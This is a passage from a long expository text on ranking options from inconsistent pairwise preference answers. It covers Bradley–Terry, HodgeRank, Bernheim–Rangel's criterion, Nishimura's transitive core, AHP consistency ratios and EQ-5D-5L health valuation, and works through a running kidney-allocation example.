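The model gives each option in these pairs a 50% chance of being chosen, even if the respondent has a strong preference in all three. When every pair comes up equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks options by their number of wins, so A, B and C tie.

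The model has the opposite problem with D and E. Every increase in A's lead over D makes the answer "A over D" a little more likely, and no answer counts against a larger lead, so the maximum-likelihood score difference is infinite. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, explain the general condition, which L. R. Ford proved in 1957. Finite scores exist only if, however we split the options into two groups, some option in each group beats some option in the other. The kidney data fail this condition because neither D nor E ever beats A, B or C. A perfectly consistent respondent's answers always fail it, because their favourite beats everything else.

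The usual remedy is regularisation, which penalises large scores. For example, an analyst can subtract λ/2 times the sum of the squared scores from the log-likelihood, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. For the kidney data, this gives the following probabilities.

| Comparison | λ = 1 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Any two of A, B and C | 50% | 50% |
| A over D | 72% | 90% |
| A over E | 81% | 98% |
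| D over E | 62% | 82% |

Both penalties give the same order, but the size of the gaps depends heavily on λ, which the analyst chose. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (Yan, 2014) proposes a different penalty and also finds in numerical studies that the penalty's strength has little effect on the ranking. An analyst can therefore be fairly confident about the order of D and E, but shouldn't interpret 72% or 90% as the respondent's certainty.

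The model's assumption about errors is more realistic than assuming that all questions are equally hard, since people make more errors on close comparisons. But it fits every pattern of choices to a single scale. If someone prefers x to y and y to z, the model implies that they will choose x over z at least as often as they make either of those choices. Its predictions can be far off for someone like the most cyclic of Tversky's students. Scores that matched his choices between neighbouring gambles would predict that he chose a over e 99.7% of the time, but he did so only 15% of the time.

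Fang and colleagues explain this by counting parameters. Five options form ten pairs, each with its own probability, but the model has only four free scores once one is fixed, so it cannot represent some patterns, including cycles.

### Using how strongly the respondent prefers each option

Suppose the kidney respondent also rates the strength of each preference from 0 to 10. They prefer A to B by 3, B to C by 2, and C to A by 1. Because these strengths differ, the analyst no longer needs an arbitrary tie-break.

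One option is to overturn the weakest answer, C over A, which gives the order A, B, C. This is the same as minimising the total strength of the contradicted answers, which is 1, 2 and 3 for the three orders. This method is reasonable if people are more likely to be wrong about weak preferences than strong ones, and if a 3 means the same on every question.

Another option is to spread the correction over all the answers. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, developed a method known as HodgeRank, which picks the scores whose differences come closest to the stated strengths. For A, B and C, it minimises

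(a − b − 3)² + (b − c − 2)² + (c − a − 1)².

If the respondent has compared every pair, no search is needed. Tran (2011) explains in *Pairwise ranking* that each option's score is the sum of its margins, counting losses as negative, divided by the number of options. A wins by 3 and loses by 1, so it scores 2/3. B loses by 3 and wins by 2, and C loses by 2 and wins by 1, so both score −1/3.

| Answer | Stated strength | Difference in scores | Remainder |
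|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B over C | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| C over A | 1 | −1 | 2 |

The remainder is the part of the answers that no scores can explain. It runs around the cycle with a strength of 2 on each pair, the average of 3, 2 and 1. The squares of the stated strengths add up to 14 and those of the remainders to 12, so the remainder accounts for 12/14, or 86%, of the total.

Jiang and colleagues call this measure a "certificate of reliability" and think an analyst shouldn't assign any ranking when the remainder is large. By this standard, the ranking of A, B and C is nearly worthless. If the three strengths were random draws from the same normal distribution, the remainder would average a third of the total and reach 86% only about 7% of the time.

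Dropping the weakest answer, C over A, leaves A over B and B over C unchanged. HodgeRank still ranks A first but changes all three answers. It cuts A's lead over B from 3 to 1, ties B with C although the respondent preferred B by 2, and reverses the preference for C over A.

The two methods can disagree about who gets the kidney. Suppose the respondent prefers A to B by 2, B to C by 6, and C to A by 1. Dropping the weakest answer, C over A, still gives the order A, B, C. HodgeRank gives B a score of 4/3, A 1/3 and C −5/3. It ranks B above A, even though the respondent directly preferred A, because the preference for B over C is so strong.

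Which result is better depends on where the errors came from. HodgeRank gives the most likely scores if every stated strength is a true difference plus an independent, normally distributed error of the same typical size. That suits a respondent whose ratings are all slightly off. If two answers are accurate and the third is a misclick, HodgeRank spreads the resulting error over all three. Jiang and colleagues also consider minimising absolute errors instead of squared errors, which is less sensitive to single large mistakes. But in a lone cycle of three, that method doesn't pick out one set of scores. With strengths of 3, 2 and 1, the absolute errors add up to 6 for any scores whose differences don't exceed the stated strengths, including three equal scores.

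Tran compared HodgeRank with two other methods, one of which is a standard tool for ratio judgments, covered in a later section. She proved that for any two of the three methods and any two orders of the same four or more options, some set of answers makes one method give the first order and the other give the second. Large disagreements are therefore possible, but the proof does not show that they are common.

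### Why a good fit doesn't mean the respondent agrees

With five options, there is always an order that agrees with at least seven of the ten answers, even if the respondent answered at random. The analyst chooses the order with the most agreement, so the number of matching answers is always between seven and ten, and nine matches are weaker evidence of accuracy than they seem.

Easy comparisons can also hide a conflict over the one decision that matters. Suppose the respondent keeps the original strengths of 3, 2 and 1, and also prefers A, B and C to D by 5 and to E by 8, and D to E by 3. HodgeRank's remainder falls from 86% of the total to 4%, because the large, consistent margins over D and E dominate. An analyst who reported only the overall fit would say that the scores explain 96% of the data, even though the cycle among the three leading candidates for the kidney remains.

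Jiang and colleagues suggest looking at where the inconsistency lies. If it is mostly within small groups of options, an analyst can trust the broad order of a long list but not whether the 27th option beats the 28th. The kidney ranking has the same problem at the top of the list, where it decides the outcome.

Fit measures how far an ordering is from the answers, not whether the respondent would accept the ordering. If a respondent who slipped once gives the same ten answers as one who follows the three-year rule, every method in this section treats them the same way. Jiang and colleagues also note that someone who judges by several criteria can have cycles that are not errors.

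Collecting more data doesn't solve this. A respondent who sincerely prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, but slips on 10% of answers, will make each of those choices about 900 times in 1,000 repetitions. The Kemeny rule will overturn the smallest majority, perhaps 893 when the others are 902 and 905, and return one order, so the analyst won't see a tie that would reveal the problem.

### Checking a repaired ordering

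An analyst can check a repair by hiding some answers, computing the order from the rest, and seeing whether it predicts the hidden ones. Doing this with each of the ten kidney answers in turn, using the fewest-contradictions method, gives these results:

- The three answers in the cycle are all wrong. If we hide C over A, for example, A over B and B over C imply A over C.
- The answers for A, B and C against E are all right, because each of the three beats D, and D beats E.
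- The answers for A, B and C against D are each right in three of the four best orders. If we hide A over D, for instance, the order B, C, D, A, E is as good as the other three.
- The answer for D against E is a guess, since both lose to everyone else.

The method scores 5.75 out of 10 on average, compared with 9 out of 10 when it is given all the answers in advance. Most of its apparent accuracy on A, B and C came from having those answers.

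Hiding one answer in a cycle of three and predicting it from the other two always gives a wrong prediction, so this check can't separate slips from sincere cycles. Asking questions again can, and the most informative one to repeat is the one whose answer the repair overturned. Suppose the analyst has chosen the order A, B, C, and the respondent slips 10% of the time. The respondent will choose C over A again 10% of the time if the order is right and 90% of the time if the cycle is sincere, so getting that answer on a single repeat is nine times as likely under a sincere cycle. An analyst can mix this question in with others so that it doesn't look like a challenge.

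Boerstler and colleagues' participants changed their answers on controversial kidney pairs so often that even a perfect account of someone's preferences couldn't predict every answer to such questions. An order that predicts 80% of new answers may therefore be about as good as possible. It helps to compare the order with a simple alternative, such as predicting that the respondent will repeat their earlier answer. If the alternative does better on the pairs in the cycle, the repair has removed a real part of the respondent's preferences.

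The other check is to show the respondent the result and ask if they accept it. The screen should list the order along with the answer it overturns, because people can easily approve a tidy list without noticing that it contradicts what they said. If several orders tie, it should show them all in random sequence. It should also let people reject every order or say that they can't decide.

Some respondents will accept whatever order a computer proposes. To measure this, a researcher can show a random subset an order that fits their answers poorly. If 60% accept the computed order and 50% accept the bad one, acceptance means very little. Nielsen and Rehbeck's control rules served the same purpose. Some respondents will probably reject the computed order, since few of the people who broke transitivity in the Bonn experiment accepted the rule and changed their choices to follow it.

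If respondents are hard to reach, the analyst can check the repairs with a random sample of them. Suppose 1,000 respondents have cycles and the analyst contacts 100, of whom 70 accept the computed order, 20 reject it and 10 can't decide. Allowing for sampling error, the analyst can expect about 60–80% of the other 900 to accept their repaired orders, provided that the people who replied are typical. The sample may also show that some kinds of repair are rejected more often than others. If people usually accept repairs that overturn slow answers and usually reject those that overturn fast ones, the analyst can make only the first kind and leave the other cycles alone.

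## Keeping only the rankings that the inconsistencies leave intact

An analyst who leaves a cycle unrepaired still has to decide how much of the rest to keep. In the kidney data, the obvious choice seems to be leaving A, B and C unranked and keeping everything else. The choice is harder when the list is long and its cycles overlap, or when the same person answers differently depending on how a screen presents the options. Welfare economists, who study whether a change makes someone better off, have worked out rules for these cases. Under these rules, the analyst accepts an incomplete ranking to avoid reversing any answer.

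### Counting only choices that never conflict

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose that x is unambiguously better than y if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the other options and circumstances. They separate the options from "ancillary conditions", features of the situation that may sway a choice but that someone choosing on the person's behalf should ignore, such as the order of the options on a screen or a number mentioned beforehand.

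Bernheim and Rangel suggest distinguishing features of an option from ancillary conditions by asking what would change if somebody else made the choice. A car's colour would stay the same, so it is a feature of the option, but the hour at which the person chose is tied to the chooser, so it is an ancillary condition.

Suppose the kidney respondent sees each pair twice, once with waiting time at the top of the file and once with family at the top. They pick A over B on the first screen and B over A on the second, but pick A over D and B over D both times. The criterion ranks A and B above D but doesn't rank them against each other, so the analyst doesn't have to decide which screen was misleading.

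The criterion can leave a wide range of options unranked. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) describe a coffee mug experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler. The median valuation of a mug was $7.12 among students who had one and could sell it, and $3.12 among students who chose between a mug and money. These were different students, but if one person held both valuations, the criterion would rank the mug above $3 and below $8, and wouldn't rank it against $4, $5, $6 or $7.

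If the person is consistent within each circumstance, the criterion amounts to a unanimity rule. For example, a shopper's valuations may shift with whatever number they have just heard, while their preferences are otherwise transitive. We can treat the shopper as a different person after each number and rank one basket above another only when all these people agree.

Bernheim and Rangel's main argument for the criterion is that no other rule ranks more pairs without overruling a choice. If another rule ranks x above y and theirs doesn't, the person must have chosen y from some set containing x, so the other rule implies that the person chose badly from that set.

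#### Why the criterion can cycle on pairs

The criterion doesn't help with the original ten kidney answers. Each pair came up once, so the respondent never chose B when A was available, C when B was, or A when C was. The criterion therefore ranks A above B, B above C and C above A, which is the original cycle.

Bernheim and Rangel avoid this by assuming that the data include a choice from every finite set of options. Suppose the criterion ranked A above B, B above C and C above A. When choosing among all three patients, the respondent couldn't have chosen B with A available, C with B available, or A with C available. But they must have chosen someone, so this cycle is impossible. The same argument works for cycles of any length.

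Taken literally, the assumption requires 26 questions for five patients and 1,013 for ten. For the kidney data, one more question is enough because only A, B and C form a cycle. If the respondent picks B from the three, A and B become unranked, because the respondent has now chosen each of them when the other was available. B still ranks above C, and C above A.

So the criterion isn't transitive even here, since B ranks above C and C above A, but B doesn't rank above A. B is still the only patient with nobody ranked above them, which is all the hospital needs. But the respondent had just picked B from the three, and under this criterion no member of a set ever ranks above the one the person chose from it.

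This approach treats a revision the same way. If the respondent sees the cycle and switches from C over A to A over C, and the analyst keeps both answers, then A and C become unranked, while A stays above B and B stays above C. A is then the only patient with nobody above them. To rank A above C as well, the analyst has to discard the first answer, and Bernheim and Rangel doubt that asking people which of their choices should count can justify this. Someone may plan on fruit for next week and then take cake when the day comes. If we ask them now which choice should count, they are again choosing from a distance, so their answer doesn't settle whether to trust choices made from a distance.

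### The transitive core

Nishimura (2018), in *The transitive core*, starts from the data that most surveys have, one answer for every pair. His rule ranks x above y if two conditions hold:

- everything that the person chose over x, they also chose over y
- everything that they chose y over, they also chose x over.

The rule counts each option as at least as good as itself, so it can rank x above y only if the person didn't choose y over x. The table applies the rule to the kidney answers.

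| Is the first patient above the second? | Who beats the first | Do they also beat the second? | Whom the second beats | Does the first beat them too? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and D: yes | C | yes | E | yes |
| D and E: yes | A, B, C | yes | nobody | – |
| A and B: no | C | no | C, D, E | not C |
| B and C: no | A | no | A, D, E | not A |
| C and A: no | B | no | B, D, E | not B |

Like A, B and C pass the test against D, and all three pass it against E. The transitive core of the kidney answers therefore ranks A, B and C above D, and D above E, but leaves A, B and C unranked among themselves. This is the partial ordering we would have drawn by hand.

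The result is always transitive. If everything that beats x also beats y, and everything that beats y also beats z, then everything that beats x also beats z. The same argument applies to the other condition.

#### The six axioms

Nishimura proves that the core is the only rule that produces a transitive ranking, possibly with gaps, and satisfies six axioms:

1. **Prudence.** Rank x at least as high as y only if the person's own answer does.
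2. **Principle of revealed preferences.** Keep the choice of x over y if no cycle involves it.
3. **Neutrality.** Renaming the options renames them in the ranking and changes nothing else.
4. **Inverse.** If every answer is the other way round, so is the ranking.
5. **Downward consistency.** If x ranks above y on the full list, it still does after the analyst drops some of the other options.
6. **Upward consistency.** If x would rank above y whichever single third option the analyst looked at alongside them, it ranks above y on the full list.

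The proof is short when the person reports no ties. Together, the two consistency axioms mean that x ranks above y on the full list exactly when it does in every group of three containing both. If a group of three has no cycle, its answers stay as they are under prudence and the principle of revealed preferences.

If a group does form a cycle, the rule can't rank any two of its options. Suppose it ranked A above B. As before, renaming the three in a circle changes nothing, so by neutrality the rule would also have to rank B above C and C above A. Transitivity would then put B above A, which violates prudence because the respondent chose A over B. So without ties, the core keeps the choice of x over y unless some third option forms a cycle with them. The inverse axiom matters only when there are ties.

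The axioms seem reasonable when the analyst has only the choices. But analysts often have more data, such as response times or ratings of preference strength, and the core gives a hesitant choice the same weight as a quick one.

#### Ties, repeated questions and missing answers

The core can rank options that people report as tied. Suppose someone prefers A to B but can't tell C from either. The core ranks them A, C, B. This makes sense if the person notices only large differences, because C must then lie between A and B to be hard to tell from both. Nishimura proves that if people always fail to notice differences below some fixed size, the core recovers their full true ranking, provided the options are spread over more than twice that size.

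The same feature can cause trouble with repeated questions. Nishimura suggests treating a pair as a tie if the person chooses one option on some occasions and the other on others. The respondent described earlier chose A over B five times out of five, B over C four times and C over A three times. C then ties with both A and B, so the core gives the order A, C, B, even though the respondent chose B over C four times out of five. An analyst with repeated answers would do better to let the majority decide each pair before applying the rule, which here leaves all three options unranked.

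Missing answers are also a problem. Suppose the respondent chooses A over B and B over C, and the survey never compares A with C. These answers don't conflict, but the core drops both. It ranks A above B only if A beats everything that B beats, and the survey didn't ask whether A beats C. Nishimura shows that no rule satisfies all six axioms once some pairs may be missing, and he leaves open what to do instead. Long surveys rarely ask about every pair, so this limitation rules out many practical uses.

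### The rational core

For lotteries, an analyst may also want the ranking to satisfy independence, the rule about mixing a third lottery into two others. Cerreia-Vioglio and Ok (2018), in *The Rational Core of Preference Relations*, look for the preferences a person would be sure about. They assume that sure rankings are transitive, satisfy independence and fit with the person's other choices. For example, if someone chooses p over q, perhaps with some doubt, and is sure q is better than r, they should choose p over r. The rational core is the largest set of rankings that meets these conditions.

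Cerreia-Vioglio and Ok prove that an analyst can find it by first taking the transitive core, then keeping a ranking of p over q only if it survives every mixture of the two with a common third lottery. Reversing the steps can leave rankings that don't belong.

Under fairly mild conditions, the rational core is another unanimity rule. It ranks p above q if p has at least as much expected utility as q under every function in a set of utility functions. Savage first chose Gamble 1 over Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 over Gamble 3. Any utility function that favours Gamble 1 over Gamble 2 also favours Gamble 3 over Gamble 4. If the core ranked Gamble 1 above Gamble 2, it would also have to rank Gamble 3 above Gamble 4, against Savage's choice. It therefore ranks neither pair, which leaves the disagreement between Savage and Allais unresolved.

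Cerreia-Vioglio and Ok also study preference reversals, in which people choose one bet over another but put a higher price on the one they turned down. They show that, under the mild assumption that people prefer more money to less, such reversals can't occur within the rational core. They conclude that reversals probably come from comparisons people feel unsure about. That is plausible, but sureness is unobservable in their theory, so it remains an interpretation. Response times would offer a test, because if the core contains the rankings people are sure of, they should answer those pairs faster than the rest.

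### How much the rules leave unranked

A rule this cautious may not rank enough options to guide a decision. Bernheim and Rangel accept that their rankings may be "extremely coarse" when choices conflict badly. They also prove that their criterion approaches the ordinary ranking as a person's choices get closer to consistency, so a few small anomalies should do little harm.

The transitive core is more sensitive to mistakes, because a single one can remove many rankings. Suppose someone ranks five options A, B, C, D, E but answers one of the ten pairwise comparisons wrong.

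| Pair they get wrong | Pairs the core ranks |
|---|---|
| Neighbours, such as A and B | 10, one of them wrongly |
| One option in between, such as A and C | 7 |
| Two options in between, such as A and D | 5 |
| A and E | 3 |

In the last row, the person chose E over A. The core keeps B over C, C over D and B over D, and doesn't rank A or E against anything. Nishimura uses an example of this kind to show that the core can keep some rankings when a rule that drops every answer involved in a cycle would leave none. However, the method that overturns the fewest answers would reverse E over A and recover the whole ranking.

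The single misclick also affects the final choice. *Preference Structures* (Nishimura and Ok, 2018) proposes a procedure for when the sure rankings don't settle the choice. The chooser first removes every option that is surely worse than another, then takes the smallest group whose members all beat everything outside it. In the example, this removes C and D. The other three form a cycle, with A over B, B over E and E over A, so the procedure allows any of them. The person could therefore end up with their worst option, even though their third and fourth choices have been removed.

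People usually slip less often on such distant pairs, so it helps to consider slips on every pair. If the person slips at random on 10% of answers, the core ranks 78% of the ten pairs on average. About 4.6% of those rankings are wrong, compared with 10% of the original answers, and most of these errors are between neighbouring options. With ten options and the same slip rate, the core ranks only 55% of pairs, because each ranking has to pass a check against every other option.

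The share of pairs ranked is also poor evidence that the preferences are real. With five options, the core ranks 42% of the pairs on average even for someone who answers by flipping a coin. Each of that person's answers has a one-in-four chance of forming a cycle with each of the three other options.

Bernheim and Rangel, like Nishimura, apply their rules to models of idealised respondents, not to survey answers, so we can't tell from their work how much of a typical respondent's ranking would survive.

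An analyst who needs a full order can rank the options by how many others each one beats. This ranking never contradicts the core, because if the core ranks x above y, x beats everything y beats and so has at least as many wins. After the slip on A and E, A and B have three wins each, C has two, and D and E have one each. Nishimura regards the core as the more reliable part of such a ranking. Ties can remain, as they do for the kidney patients.

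### Ranking more by explaining the conflict

The other way to rank more options is to find out why the answers conflict. Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to set aside a choice if there is evidence that the person misperceived the options. Suppose someone chooses x when they hear the options described and y when part of the description is in writing. If we learn that the room was dark, we should trust the choice of x. Similarly, American visitors to Britain often look only to the left before stepping into the road, but this isn't evidence that they want to be hit by a car.

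Evidence about which choice to trust has to come from outside the choices. Bernheim and Rangel are wary of trusting whichever choice the person makes more often, because the person may choose better in the unusual circumstance. For example, a respondent might read the patients' files properly only on the one screen with large type.

Rubinstein and Salant (2012) go further and assume a model of how circumstances distort choice. In Nishimura's summary, the analyst observes several rankings, one for each way of framing the question, and looks for a single underlying ranking that could have produced them all.

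Suppose one screen leads a respondent to rank three patients A, B, C, and another leads them to rank the same patients B, C, A. Bernheim and Rangel's criterion ranks B above C but leaves A unranked, because the screens disagree about A. Now assume that a screen can swap at most one adjacent pair in the respondent's true ranking. The true ranking must then be B, A, C, because it is the only order within one swap of both answers, even though the respondent never gave it.

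The extra information comes entirely from the assumption that a screen can swap only one pair. If it could swap two, four of the six possible orders would fit the same answers, and the analyst would again know very little. This kind of model is worth using only if separate evidence supports it, such as an experiment that asks people to study the files at length and then shows them the same patients on both screens.

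### Whether there is a consistent preference to recover

Infante and colleagues object to the idea behind this work, which they call "preference purification", a term from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. An analyst who purifies preferences treats inconsistent choices as mistakes, works out what the person would have preferred without the mistakes, and uses these preferences to judge what is good for the person. Infante and colleagues argue that this assumes an "inner rational agent" with a full set of consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts its actions.

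They test the idea on a man called Joe, who is choosing between cream cake and fruit in a cafeteria and takes whichever is displayed more prominently. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also perfect attention, unlimited information, flawless reasoning and complete self-control. According to the purifiers, SuperReasoner's choice reveals Joe's true preference. But suppose the facts about health and pleasure don't settle which is better. SuperReasoner still feels drawn to the more prominent dish, and taking it breaks no principle of good reasoning. So correcting every error needn't remove the effect of the display.

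If a rational person must rank every pair, SuperReasoner would have to invent a preference between cake and fruit, and there is no reason to think Joe had that preference all along. Infante and colleagues think Savage's second thoughts illustrate this, since his axioms didn't determine which choice he should change.

The argument applies to the kidney respondent too. With unlimited attention, they might see that the three-year rule produces a cycle and give it up, but they would not necessarily find that they already had a ranking of A, B and C.

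I think this objection weakens methods that compute a complete ranking more than those that leave gaps. If careful reasoning can leave cake and fruit unranked, an ordering with gaps may describe the person accurately. Nishimura assumes that mistakes have obscured a complete and transitive true preference, and the objection applies to that assumption. His rule produces the same ordering without it, but we would then need a different reason to care about the axioms. Bernheim and Rangel explicitly avoid the assumption. They respect choices because they are choices, whether or not they reflect an underlying preference, and come close to purification only when they discard suspect ones. Infante and colleagues find the version without discarding rather unhelpful, since it just leaves the planner to live with the ambiguity.

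#### Hausman's reply

Hausman's own position is more modest than the one under attack. He defines a preference as a ranking that takes into account everything the person thinks relevant. Like John Broome, he argues that such rankings have to be transitive, but he doesn't claim that they have to be complete. He treats preferences as evidence about what is good for people, though he doesn't think that satisfying them is what makes a life go well. In his view, the evidence is better when the analyst has removed the effects of inattention, overconfidence and similar flaws.

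He replied by dividing the critique into three charges: that purified preferences have no psychological basis, that there is little evidence about what they are, and that policy should help people to choose instead of satisfying such preferences. He questioned all three and distinguished his view from the behavioural economists'. In *‘On the Econ within’*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledged that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they criticise.

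In practice, the more serious difficulty is finding evidence of what went wrong. If we know that, as with the pedestrians, we can purify a choice without believing in an inner agent. Infante and colleagues accept that someone who picks the more expensive of two identical energy tariffs has made a mistake, because everyone can agree on which price is lower. People don't agree in this way on how to rank apples and chocolate bars, or kidney patients.

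*The Econ within or the Econ above* offers a later defence of purification. It distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. On the structural account, a purified preference is one that fits with the person's other attitudes, so no inner reasoner has to exist. This answers the psychological objection, but often more than one ranking fits, as the kidney answers show.

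#### Sugden's alternative

Robert Sugden, one of the three critics, would stop trying to measure how well people's preferences are satisfied. In *The Opportunity Criterion* (2004), he proposed judging economic arrangements by the opportunities they give people, whether or not those people choose coherently. In the cafeteria, this means offering both cake and fruit at prices people can afford and letting Joe choose. Nobody has to know which he really prefers, and he does nothing wrong if he chooses differently tomorrow.

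Giving people more opportunities works when they choose for themselves, which explains why markets are still useful when shoppers are inconsistent. But the kidney respondent's answers are meant to guide a hospital's decision about other people, and giving the respondent more opportunities doesn't help the hospital decide whom to treat. When one decision has to serve several people, or the person affected can't choose at the time, someone still has to turn the answers into a ranking or decide by other means.

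## Decision analysis and health valuation, where both methods are in use

Decision analysts and health economists have spent decades turning people's answers into numbers that organisations act on. Decision analysts help companies and public bodies weigh criteria against each other. Health economists estimate how bad the public thinks different health problems are, so that a health service can compare treatments. Both groups ask respondents to reconsider some answers, and both also change or delete answers themselves.

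### The analytic hierarchy process

In the analytic hierarchy process, which Thomas Saaty introduced in 1977, people state how many times more important one criterion is than another, usually on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9. The analyst computes a weight for each criterion from these comparisons, scores the options on each criterion in the same way, and adds up the weighted scores.

Suppose the hospital asks the kidney respondent how much three criteria should count. The respondent says that waiting time is 3 times as important as having young children, that having young children is 3 times as important as age, and that waiting time and age are equally important. The first two answers imply that waiting time is 9 times as important as age, so the third conflicts with them. The analyst enters the answers in a matrix, with the reciprocal of each answer in the mirror position.

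| | Waiting time | Young children | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting time | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Young children | 1/3 | 1 | 3 |
| Age | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |

Saaty's weights are the ones that come back unchanged, apart from a common multiplier, when we multiply the matrix by them. (Mathematicians call such a list the principal eigenvector.) Here they are 46%, 32% and 22%. The waiting-time row gives 1 × 0.46 + 3 × 0.32 + 1 × 0.22 = 1.64, which is about 3.56 times 0.46, and the other two rows have the same multiplier. If the answers were perfectly consistent, the multiplier, λmax, would equal the number of criteria, n. It grows as the answers become less consistent, so Saaty measures inconsistency with

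CI = (λmax − n) / (n − 1) = (3.56 − 3) / 2 = 0.28.

He then divides this consistency index by the random index, which is the average consistency index of matrices filled in at random. For three criteria the random index is 0.58, so the consistency ratio is 0.28 / 0.58, or about 0.48, which means the answers are nearly half as inconsistent as random ones. Saaty advises revising the answers if the ratio is above 0.1.

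Researchers have proposed many other measures of inconsistency, but according to *On reducing inconsistency of pairwise comparison matrices below an acceptance threshold* (2013), Saaty's was the only one in 35 years to gain a generally accepted cut-off. *Classifying Inconsistency in AHP Pairwise Comparison Matrices Using Machine Learning* (2025) objects to using random matrices as the benchmark because they don't resemble people's judgments.

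The ratio also doesn't test for cycles. Someone who answers 3, 3 and 3 ranks the criteria transitively but fails with a ratio of 0.12. Someone whose answers contain a cycle can pass, because consistent answers about D and E mask the cycle, as they did with HodgeRank. For example, if the kidney respondent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A by a factor of 2 each, all three to D by 3 and to E by 6, and D to E by 2, the ratio is only 0.07.

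A threshold can also affect how people revise. If the respondent keeps the first two answers about the criteria, any whole number from 4 to 9 for waiting time against age brings the ratio below 0.1. With 9, the weights are 69%, 23% and 8%, and with 4 they are 61%, 27% and 12%. A respondent who raises the answer until a warning disappears will stop at 4, and that answer may not reflect how important they think age is.

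### Repairing the matrix automatically

The analyst can also compute weights without changing the answers. With three criteria, the geometric mean of each row gives the same weights as Saaty's method. The row means are 1.44, 1 and 0.69, and dividing each by their sum gives 46%, 32% and 22%. Taking geometric means is equivalent to applying HodgeRank to the logarithms of the answers, so it spreads the correction over all of them. The weights imply ratios of 1.44, 1.44 and 2.08, where the respondent said 3, 3 and 1. Tran proved that with four or more criteria, the geometric mean and Saaty's method can rank them differently.

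A respondent who thinks again is more likely to change one answer. Any of the three will do.

| Who changes what | Waiting time | Young children | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst takes geometric means | 46% | 32% | 22% |
| Respondent: waiting time is 9 times as important as age | 69% | 23% | 8% |
| Respondent: age is 3 times as important as young children | 43% | 14% | 43% |
| Respondent: young children are 3 times as important as waiting time | 20% | 60% | 20% |

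The geometric mean matches none of these revisions, which put waiting time anywhere from 20% to 69%.

Other algorithms change the matrix itself until it passes the test. *On reducing inconsistency of pairwise comparison matrices below an acceptance threshold* treats this as an optimisation problem in which the program changes as few answers as possible, or gets as close to consistency as it can with a fixed number of changes. In the example above, one change is enough, but three possible changes tie, as they would with the kidney patients. The method is meant for software that lets the decision maker review the matrix in real time, so the program can find the candidates for revision and the person can choose among them.

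Some methods make many small corrections instead. *A gradient method for inconsistency reduction of pairwise comparisons matrices* (2021) proposes one and cites others that use greedy algorithms or linear and nonlinear programming. A simple version moves every answer part of the way towards the ratio that the weights imply. If it moves the respondent's answers a little over halfway on a logarithmic scale, they become about 2, 2 and 1.5, and the consistency ratio drops just below 0.1. The matrix now passes without any new information from the respondent, but the weights are still 46%, 32% and 22%, so the hospital would make the same decision as before.

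Few experiments have asked people what they think of such repairs. The best-known is Linares (2009), *Are inconsistent decisions better?*, which concluded that removing intransitive answers did not make the results represent decision makers' preferences any better. According to *Comparing inconsistency of Pairwise Comparison Matrices depending on entries*, eighteen students ranked cars using the analytic hierarchy process, an algorithm removed the inconsistencies and produced a new ranking, and most of the students said in a questionnaire that the new ranking did not reflect their preferences better. "Most" could mean as few as ten students, and a student who thought the two rankings equally good would also have said no. Still, most of the students saw the repaired ranking and found it no better, which is a poor result for a procedure meant to improve the ranking.

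Two other experiments were more favorable to the analytic hierarchy process as a whole, though neither tested the repair. Huizingh and Vrolijk (1997) found that people choosing a room to rent were more satisfied with its recommendation than with a random one, which is a weak test. Ishizaka and colleagues (2011) asked people for their own ranking at the start, after the pairwise comparisons, and after seeing the computed ranking. All three were similar to the computed ranking.

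A direct comparison would ask people to revise their own matrices, then later have them choose between the weights from their revision and the weights from the algorithm, without saying which is which. *Inconsistency in the analytic hierarchy process under data uncertainties* (2026) recommends that the expert repair a matrix that isn't consistent enough, and that the analyst otherwise exclude it. Until there is good evidence from tests like this comparison, that advice seems sensible for small groups of experts. Exclusion is more harmful when the respondents are supposed to represent the public, as they are in health valuation.

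### Putting a value on a health state

The EQ-5D-5L is a questionnaire that describes a person's health on five dimensions: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Each has five levels, from no problems (1) to extreme problems (5), which makes 3,125 possible health states. State 21111 means slight problems with walking and none on the other four dimensions, and 55555 is the worst state. A "value set" gives each state a number on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is being dead. Health services multiply these numbers by years of life to compare treatments.

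Researchers estimate the values of health states from interviews with members of the public. *Overview, Update, and Lessons Learned From the International EQ-5D-5L Valuation Work* (Stolk, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual method, composite time trade-off. The respondent chooses between ten years in a health state and a shorter life of x years in full health. The interviewer's software varies x until the respondent finds the two equally good, and the state's value is x/10. Someone who finds six years in full health as good as ten years with severe pain gives that state a value of 0.6.

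If the respondent thinks a state is worse than being dead, no positive x will make them indifferent. They then choose between x years in full health and 20 years of life, with ten in full health followed by ten in the bad state. The value is (x − 10)/10, so being indifferent at four years gives −0.6. The lowest possible value is −1.

Because every state gets a number, the answers can't form a cycle, but they can still contradict the descriptions of the states. A state is logically better than another if it is better on at least one dimension and no worse on the others. For example, 21111 is logically better than 22111. Answers are logically inconsistent if the respondent gives the worse state the higher value. This differs from the conflict among the kidney patients because the researcher already knows which state should come first. The researcher still doesn't know which of the two values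 is wrong.

In the first national studies, in 2012 and 2013, roughly 20% of respondents valued at least one state below 55555. Stolk and colleagues blame this partly on how the interviews went. Some interviewers never explained the questions about states worse than dead, and some respondents seem to have declared themselves indifferent early to finish sooner, so their answers clustered on the values that take only a few steps to reach.

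The researchers first tried to improve the interviewing by adding practice questions and monitoring interviewers while the study was still running. The software flags an interview if, for example, the respondent finished all ten valuations in under five minutes or valued 55555 at least 0.5 above their lowest-valued state. An interviewer with flags on 40% or more of their first ten interviews gets more training, and if the next ten are no better, the researchers may drop the interviewer and all their data. Stolk and colleagues report that inconsistencies fell sharply in the studies that followed this protocol.

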